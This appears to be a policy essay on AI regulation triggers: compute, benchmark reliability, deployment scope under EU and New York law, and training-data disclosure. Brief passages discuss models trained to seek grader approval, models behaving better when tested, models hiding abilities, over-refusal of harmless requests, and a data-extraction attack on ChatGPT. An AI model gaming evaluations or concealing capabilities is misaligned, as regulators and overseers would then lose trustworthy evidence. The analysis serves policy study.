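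The missing error margins matter most for a law that uses a cutoff score. Suppose a statute applies to any model that scores above 70% on a test of 200 questions. At that level the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, so chance would largely decide whether the law covered a model with a true ability of 68%. A test of 5,000 questions would cut the margin to a little over 1 point, but the extra questions would not help if they measured the wrong thing.

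### Leaks, ceilings and effort

A score can also mislead when test questions, or close variants of them, get into the training data, and the model reproduces memorized answers instead of working them out. This is called contamination. Models did markedly worse when researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers are honest. If a whole industry keeps the techniques that raise a particular score, those techniques will end up suiting that test.

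Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence, but it prevents outsiders from examining them. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) points out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two well-known tests of professional work, release only some of their tasks or restrict access to the reference answers. For a test with legal consequences, secrecy is probably worth the loss of outside scrutiny, provided that someone other than the developer holds the questions and publishes the retired ones.

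A test is saturated when most models score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a survey of sixty benchmarks that found nearly half saturated, with older ones the worst affected.

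Biology benchmarks were most useful when models scored poorly, because a poor score was decent evidence of low risk. Companies used to argue that a model was safe to release because it did worse than experts. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. A good score doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. In the earlier invented example of 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, a saturated test would flag all 200, giving it perfect recall but 5% precision.

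Scores also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a capability. Testers choose the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and how long the model may reason. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an older project. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks (a correlation of 0.74) and poorly on four (0.25), probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both sets, so the exact figures mean little, but changing the prompt can evidently change how models rank.

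Refusals cause a similar problem. *ABC-Bench* leaves them out of the calculation, while another biology study, described below, scored them as zero on one of its tests. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 60 right scores 80% if refusals are left out and 48% if they count as zero. The 80% figure is the better guide to what someone could do after getting round the safeguards, and the 48% figure to what an ordinary user would get. A statute has to specify which score it uses. It should also fix the tools and computing budget for the test, since a developer hoping to stay under a capability limit has an incentive to test less thoroughly.

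### Software: working code and useful code

The best-documented comparison between scores and outcomes is in software. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real problems in open-source projects and grades each fix with automated tests. METR (2026) showed 296 AI-written fixes to four people who maintain three of those projects, without telling them whether a person or a machine wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automated tests.

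Maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that their projects had already adopted, so METR rescaled the models' results, counting a 34% acceptance rate as 50%. After that adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below benchmark scores on average. Some rejected fixes were just untidy, while others failed to solve the problem or broke something else. The models had one attempt and no feedback, which is stricter than normal practice, and METR thinks better prompting could close much of the gap.

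If a test always overstated usefulness by 24 points, a regulator could correct for it by subtracting 24. That correction would not work if the gap changed, and METR found some sign that it was growing by almost 10 points a year, though the result weakened when METR looked only at the best model of each period.

AI models that can solve many coding benchmark problems on their own can still slow experienced developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The experiment randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Tasks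 took 19% longer when developers could use AI, even though the best models of the day could solve 40–52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time, so replacing trials with questionnaires could mislead regulators. Introducing a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) says surveys are flawed because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities, but still useful.

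METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. The true saving was therefore probably larger than the measured one, and this kind of trial gets harder to run as the tools improve.

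By mid-2026 the evidence had moved further. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate is based on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and it assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the estimate. In hindsight, the benchmark scores of early 2025 were a better guide to what developers would later get from the tools than to what they were getting at the time.

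### Biology: the screen and the laboratory bench

Many laws and company policies address the risk that models will help amateurs make biological weapons, and the gap between score and outcome was wider in this area. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models with safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

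Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result beforehand. These are their median forecasts:

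| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with strong records) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, apparently because they overestimated what any beginner could do at a laboratory bench.

The models may still have helped. There were so few successes that the confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group by the usual formula, four times as many as took part. People with AI also did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all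 the tasks and estimate that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The same generation of models made a large difference on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

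Benchmarks therefore predicted beginners' performance on a screen much better than their performance on hands-on tasks. This is unsurprising, because the outcome Zhang and colleagues measured was itself a set of benchmark scores. Their study shows that a model's knowledge passes to its user, which some people doubted, but it didn't test the later steps.

The difficulty of laboratory work may not protect anyone for long. *ABC-Bench* confirmed that one OpenAI model could write and run instructions for a laboratory robot that then assembled DNA. The trial covered only beginners, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says people with some university biology may gain more because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Participants in both studies also used models from 2025, and today's models are much more capable.

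Most other trials have been far too small to settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several, including laboratory trials with 8 and 10 participants. Many found no significant uplift, but one trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 measured a 2.53-fold uplift. Even a small trial can change a decision. Zhang and colleagues say Anthropic's own trials helped persuade it to release that model under stricter safeguards.

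The choice of comparison can also change the answer. Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 did (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds, but if every company compares its model with the last one released, each can report a small increase while the total increase grows large. Reflection acknowledges that its trial's result was not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

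Even a large laboratory trial would measure only a proxy for harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Someone able to make a virus would cause an outbreak only if they also wanted to, obtained the materials and avoided being caught.

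### Paid work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a rare direct measurement of how training compute affects people's work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes, and professionals graded the results. Having a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, and a tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 6.3%.

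However, the quality of the work people produced with the models stayed flat as compute increased, even though the quality of the models' output alone rose steadily. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work is good enough. AI added $0.34 a minute to participants' earnings on tasks that involved several steps with other software, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. Participants had only a text chatbot, so current agents would probably do better on the multi-step tasks.

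Zhu examined whether four economic benchmarks, built from professional tasks, measure anything that the usual academic ones miss. The data came from a public leaderboard of 421 model configurations (the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice). Scores on the twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. Among the 96 configurations with complete results, a single underlying factor accounted for most of the variation, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. However, a model with several factors predicted both economic and academic scores slightly better than one general index did.

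Zhu's data do not include wages, sales or jobs, so they cannot show which benchmark best predicts economic effects. They do suggest that adding a benchmark of work-like tasks to an academic one will give a regulator less new information than the added benchmark's name implies.

### Safety scores that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlate highly with both capability and training compute. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If a law required a minimum score on such a benchmark, a developer could comply by training a larger model, which might also be better at causing harm.

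In September 2026, Desai and colleagues studied the problem again with a wider set of tests. They found that model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with one another. For example, a typical question on BBQ, a common bias test, mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick the man, but so may a model that misreads the text, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new commercial model.

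Tests of refusal were the main exception. They measured something distinct from capability, and models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. If a law set only a minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests, it would push developers towards models that refuse harmless questions from nurses and chemistry students. The law would also need to set a maximum refusal rate for harmless requests.

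Safety tests that share a name also often disagreed. In one analysis, the scoring method explained the similarities between tests better than the subject did, particularly when another AI model acted as judge. Desai and colleagues caution that the tests aren't necessarily bad, since "bias" may be several different things. Either way, a statute that requires a "bias evaluation" without naming one lets the developer pick the test on which its model does best.

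Højmark and colleagues found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026) that reinforcement learning can train models to seek their grader's approval. Such a model might behave better in an official test than with an ordinary user. A legal pass mark would also give its developer a reason to train on whatever resembled the test. The problem is worse for tests of tendencies than for tests of ability, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, although it could hide one it has. Regulators who rely on tests of behaviour will need some that a model can't easily distinguish from normal use.

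### Who can check a score

A developer knows its model best and can test it before anyone else, without safeguards and with as much computing power as it likes. It also has the most to lose from a bad result. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outsiders who read the published score can rarely tell exactly how the developer ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld unwelcome findings.

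Outside evaluators can repeat many tests once a model is on sale. On the leaderboard that Zhu used, for example, a single independent operator runs every model through the same set-up, which makes the scores comparable across companies. Evaluators need the company's permission to test a model before release or one kept for internal use. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can then influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the public sees it. They recommend regular outside audits with access to confidential information. Bommasani and colleagues told California that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and they recommend legal protection for outside evaluators.

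A government institute is the best place to hold secret or hazardous test questions, because it can keep them confidential and has no product to sell. It can also supply common tools, which make it easier for others to repeat a result. *ABC-Bench* and Zhang and colleagues both used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI institute.

The public can rerun open benchmarks on released models. Few people will, but a handful of competent enthusiasts is enough to catch a false claim. Training compute is harder for outsiders to check because they can only estimate it. The public also can't rerun tests for weapons-related abilities, because publishing the questions and answers could be dangerous.

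### An imperfect test against an indirect measure

Defenders of evaluations can accept nearly all of this and still prefer evaluation scores to compute as a basis for regulation. Koessler and colleagues would use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and risk estimates to help set the capability limits. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 supports this preference, since any competent capability test would have distinguished the two models despite their nearly identical pre-training loss.

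In the trials of software and laboratory work, scores mostly overstated what people could achieve at the time. Such errors lower a trigger's precision, which is tolerable if the duty it imposes is light or reversible. Regulators should worry more about low-effort testing and models that hide their abilities, because these lower the trigger's recall. A compute threshold also has recall problems, as Anthropic's efficient models have shown, and better testing cannot fix them. On balance, the defenders are right about decisions made after training, as long as someone other than the developer controls the test conditions.

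Trials could then show what a given score means in practice. METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using cheap benchmarks for each release in between, since companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Four leading models came out during the Active Site trial. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if the next trial finds more risk than the benchmarks did. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the model. For downloadable models, a regulator would have to act on the score before any trial could confirm it.

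## Does knowing where and how widely a system is used predict harm better?

Compute totals and test scores describe a model, but people are harmed by particular uses of it. The same model can help a student revise for an exam or help an official decide whether a family keeps its housing benefit, and a mistake does far more damage in the second case. Deployment scope means where a system is used, by whom, how widely and with what powers. Regulators can measure at least five parts of it separately.

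| Part | What an official could record | Who knows it first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | The industry or public service using the system | The seller and the buyer | At the sale |
| Number of users | Average monthly users | The company running the service | Months after launch |
| Decision affected | Hiring, credit or medical treatment, and how much the output counts | The organization making the decision | When it adopts the system |
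| An agent's powers | Permission to send messages, spend money, change files or run code | Whoever sets up the agent | At set-up, though it can change any day |
| Internal or public use | Whether anyone outside the developer has access | The developer | Before launch |

These facts lie closer to harm than compute does because they bear on parts of the harm that a model's inputs leave out. Roughly:

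expected harm = number of uses × chance that a use causes harm × damage when it does

User numbers bear on the first term, compute and test scores mainly help to estimate the second, and the sector and the decision bear on the third. An agent's powers affect both the second and the third. For example, a person has a chance to catch a wrong amount if an agent can only draft a payment, but if the agent can send it, people may not notice the error until the money has gone.

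Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users who each hold 20 conversations a month, and one conversation in 10 million does serious harm, for a total of 100 serious harms a month. Suppose also that a benefits office runs a much simpler system on 20,000 applicants a month and wrongly refuses 1% of them, which adds up to 200 serious harms. The chatbot reaches 2,500 times as many people but does half as much serious harm. A rule triggered by user numbers alone would miss the benefits system, and one triggered by sector alone would miss the chatbot.

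There is little direct evidence that knowing where and how widely a system is used predicts harm better. The coding and laboratory trials did not compare sectors or agents with different powers, so the argument rests mostly on reasoning about how a system's use leads to harm. This argument is strong for everyday harms but weak for rare catastrophes.

The drawback is that nobody can count a product's users before its release, and customers find uses that the developer never planned. Legislators can wait for the facts and act late, or ask companies to declare their plans and rely on their word. The EU takes the first approach in one law and the second in another.

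### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can count as high-risk under the AI Act. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law requires an outside body to check that product. The second covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, so most software in those areas is not high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting, exam-scoring and credit-scoring software as examples of high-risk uses. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements for things such as accuracy and human oversight.

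In most cases, whether an AI system counts as high-risk in the EU depends on how its provider, the company that puts it on the market, describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on a system's "intended purpose", which officials read from its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Providers have to classify a system before launch, so it can be high-risk even if nobody ever uses it. The EU's list therefore measures declared rather than actual use. This information is available early, and outsiders can compare a company's classification with its advertising. It doesn't include how many people the system affects or what happens to them.

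Chatbots are hard to classify because they have no single purpose. Under the draft, the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. Even a well-drafted exclusion will not stop a recruiter from using a chatbot to screen CVs. A firm that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, but an authority would first have to find out about the new use.

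Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's classification. A provider also cannot escape classification by splitting one system into several modules or linked agents, because officials would assess them together. Small differences in use can still determine whether a system is on the list. For example, the list includes software that rates a person's credit but not software that rates companies' credit from their accounts, even if the two use the same model.

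A provider can also exempt its own system from the listed uses. It must show that the system poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
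- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The law firm Freshfields describes this as a self-declaration, and its example of a procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never qualify. The exemption should improve the list's precision, but the company that first judges whether a system qualifies also saves money by claiming the exemption. As a safeguard, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, still requires providers to document their reasoning and enter exempted systems in an EU database, although with less detail than before. An authority can check the database for doubtful claims, which is much easier than searching the whole market.

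None of this has yet had a practical test, because the EU has postponed the duties.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay began with the missing technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission wanted them by April 2025. Europe's standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and had published only one of them by October 2026. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied.

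Parliament and the Council also confirmed a grace period for systems already on the market. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A longer delay therefore lets more products qualify for the grace period. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Whether or not those demands are excessive, the criticism of the delay is fair, because the delay has given the EU no evidence about whether its list of high-risk uses picks out the harmful ones.

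### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines, bases some duties on how many people actually use a service. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce risks to such things as public security, elections and the well-being of minors. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

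Companies count their own users. Search engines must publish their average monthly "active recipients" at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe* defines a recipient as someone who views or interacts with the service, so a person can count without having an account or buying anything. The definition is open to dispute, and Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in March that the Commission had not explained exactly how it calculated a platform's users.

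This problem decided a case brought by the German fashion retailer Zalando. More than 83 million people a month used its site, but the law covered only the part where other companies sold goods. Zalando estimated from sales that about 30 million people were exposed to those sellers, which would have put it below the threshold. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million because Zalando could not separate those people from its other users. Zalando planned to appeal, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2025). The ruling probably overstates the number of people exposed, but it makes the company that could have collected the missing information bear the consequences of not having it.

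ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to meet the trigger and be designated, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Its search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT in April 2026, when the figure reached about 159 million, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

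The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, about 15 months after the end of the half-year in which ChatGPT search clearly passed the user threshold. The user count was simple, but officials also had to decide what kind of service a chatbot is.

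Classifying ChatGPT as a "search engine" leaves a gap. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million average monthly users for the six months to September 2026, but counts only people who used the search features. People can do much with ChatGPT, including asking for advice, without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could fall under the duty to assess "related systems", but the Commission has not settled the point. For now, the published count may leave out many of the conversations that pose risks to mental health.

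User numbers are a good measure of how many people a fault could reach, but not of how bad the fault would be. Zalando, which sells clothes and beauty products, is over the same threshold as ChatGPT. Basing duties on user numbers makes more sense given that the first duty is to find out what the risks are.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to a tool based on its effect on a decision. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, and must publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so its effect depends on people seeing the ratios.

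Whether the law applies to a tool is much harder to see than the ratios. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview is outside the law. Applicants can't see the weighting, and the employer has a reason to understate it, because a poor published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

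In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found bias audits for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants for 13 (3.3%). These are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a covered tool. An employer with no audit on its website might have been breaking the law, might have used no such software, or might have decided that its recruiters gave the score too little weight for the law to apply. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

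The city's enforcers did little better. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the 311 helpline, staff failed to direct 75% of them correctly. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

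Poor administration explains part of this, and the helpline is easy to fix. A deeper weakness of the complaint system was that applicants rarely know that software has scored them or how much the score counted. Two public bodies can also disagree after examining the same companies, as the counts of 1 and 17 show, though these include potential violations that have not been proven.

The Zalando ruling, which counted missing information against the company, suggests a remedy for New York, where missing information has worked in employers' favour. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement about its hiring software, even if only to say that it uses none or considers itself exempt. Failing to file would then itself be a violation. The EU's register of exempted systems is similar, but it covers providers and won't show how each employer uses a tool.

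Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As Bommasani and colleagues noted, it imposed a duty of care on developers and users of AI to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. Because the original law never took effect, it provides no evidence about how well its trigger would have worked.

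### Uses that nobody can count

Laws based on how an AI system is used need someone who can observe that use. With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, there may be no one who can. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one copy might serve a single hobbyist or an app with a million customers, and people can share copies. Someone who retrains the model can also remove its built-in safeguards.

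Providers that run models on their own servers can see much more. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. The methods work against ordinary users when the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a technically advanced government that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does.

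Even a cooperative developer may know little about how its model is finally used. A robotaxi company can count accidents per mile because it runs the cars, but a model developer often sells access to another company, which builds a product for a third. The developer might see requests to summarize documents without knowing that the summaries guide decisions about patients or military targets. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, the company's Claude model had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Whether or not Claude contributed to the strike, the case shows that a reporting duty placed only on the developer can fail when the stakes are highest,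 and that the military customer would have to report as well.

Internal deployment creates the opposite problem, because the developer can see everything about how the system is used but outsiders can see almost nothing. A company may give a new model to a few thousand employees, with access to its code and computing clusters, months before any public release. That is too few users to meet any plausible threshold. Yet such a model could help attackers who stole it, damage the company's systems, or speed up development of its successor. Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers suggests that internal use already matters a great deal.

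Existing laws partly cover internal use. Ansari cites an analysis that found the EU's AI Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how its duties would apply to them in practice. The Act also covers a company's own use only within the EU, and most leading developers do their research elsewhere. California's SB 53 is more direct, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But that duty applies only above the law's compute threshold, which McCandlish blamed for leaving out the Hugging Face incident. The summaries are also confidential, so voters cannot see them.

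### Is it enough to regulate uses?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the best argument for concentrating on use. The information needed to tell a phishing email from honest marketing usually lies outside the model, so they would put most defences outside it too, for example in email filters. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, goes further and wants governments to punish harmful uses without regulating development.

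This approach suits hiring, credit and public benefits because an identifiable organization makes each decision, existing law already forbids much of the harm, and a court can often compensate the victim. New York's experience is a reason to improve the test for when rules on hiring tools apply, rather than to abandon those rules.

Regulating by use works poorly for other harms. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not register that purpose, and punishing them afterwards does not undo the harm. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for its own staff may never enter a listed sector. When a flaw in one model affects thousands of products, rules for individual hospitals and banks require each of them to find a problem that only the developer can correct.

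Lists of uses also become outdated. The EU's original list of banned practices did not include "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. After such images spread widely, Parliament and the Council added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for this purpose, and also general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. To ban this use, legislators ended up regulating how companies build models, because no authority could supervise each of the millions of people a single image generator can serve.

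The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III and must review the list every year. These updates help when a harm develops slowly and its victims are visible. For a model that is downloadable or used internally, the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach in time. Rules for those models have to rely on properties officials can examine before anyone declares a use, such as the model's capabilities or training data.

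## What can regulators learn from training data?

Developers collect training data before they have a model to test, so regulators can in principle examine it earlier than any capability. But there is far too much of it for people to read in full. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 57,000 years to read it. Inspectors therefore depend on summaries, samples and automated searches, which make some properties of a dataset much easier to establish than others.

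| Property | What the finished model reveals | What the developer's records reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Some, if the model reproduces a text word for word | Crawl logs and download records |
| Size | Almost nothing | Counts of tokens, images and hours |
| Dates | A rough end date, from questions about recent events | Collection logs |
| Licences | Nothing | Contracts and the terms attached to each dataset |
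| Personal data | Some, if the model repeats a person's details | Results of automated scans |
| Representation of groups | Indirect signs, from gaps in performance | Counts, where the data has group labels |
| Hazardous content | Indirect signs, from tests of what the model knows | Results of keyword searches and classifiers |

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a developer trained a model on a particular text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, partly by telling it to repeat one word forever. But models memorize only a small part of their training data, so failing to recover a passage doesn't show that it was absent. Researchers also test whether a model predicts a text unusually well, which could indicate that the text was in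 its training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that such methods barely beat guessing in most settings. A developer has to open its records to show that it didn't use a text.

*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* treats it as an open question whether inspectors can check training data through the model alone or need disclosure. They surely need disclosure to check the data's sources and licences.

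### What the EU and California require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which asks for different amounts of detail about different sources:

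- Public datasets: the name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on).
- Web pages the provider collected itself: the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content came from each. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.
- Licensed data: only whether the provider has licences and which types of media they cover.
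- User data: whether the provider trained on it, and which products it came from.
- Synthetic data: the names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market.

Developers don't have to report the proportions of their sources on the form. They report size only in three bands, which for text divide at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, who compares the published summaries, points out that the top band includes Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as well as an open model with three billion parameters. Nobody can estimate training compute from a band that wide. Open Future, a group that had proposed a more demanding form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission accepted approximate ranges instead of precise figures.

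The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office may check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular book or photograph. Copyright holders have to investigate that themselves, using the form as a starting point.

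California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), developers must disclose the data's sources, when they collected it, whether they are still collecting it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) gives the example of an illustrator wondering whether xAI's Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She might learn the name of a dataset and a collection period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

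### What developers have disclosed

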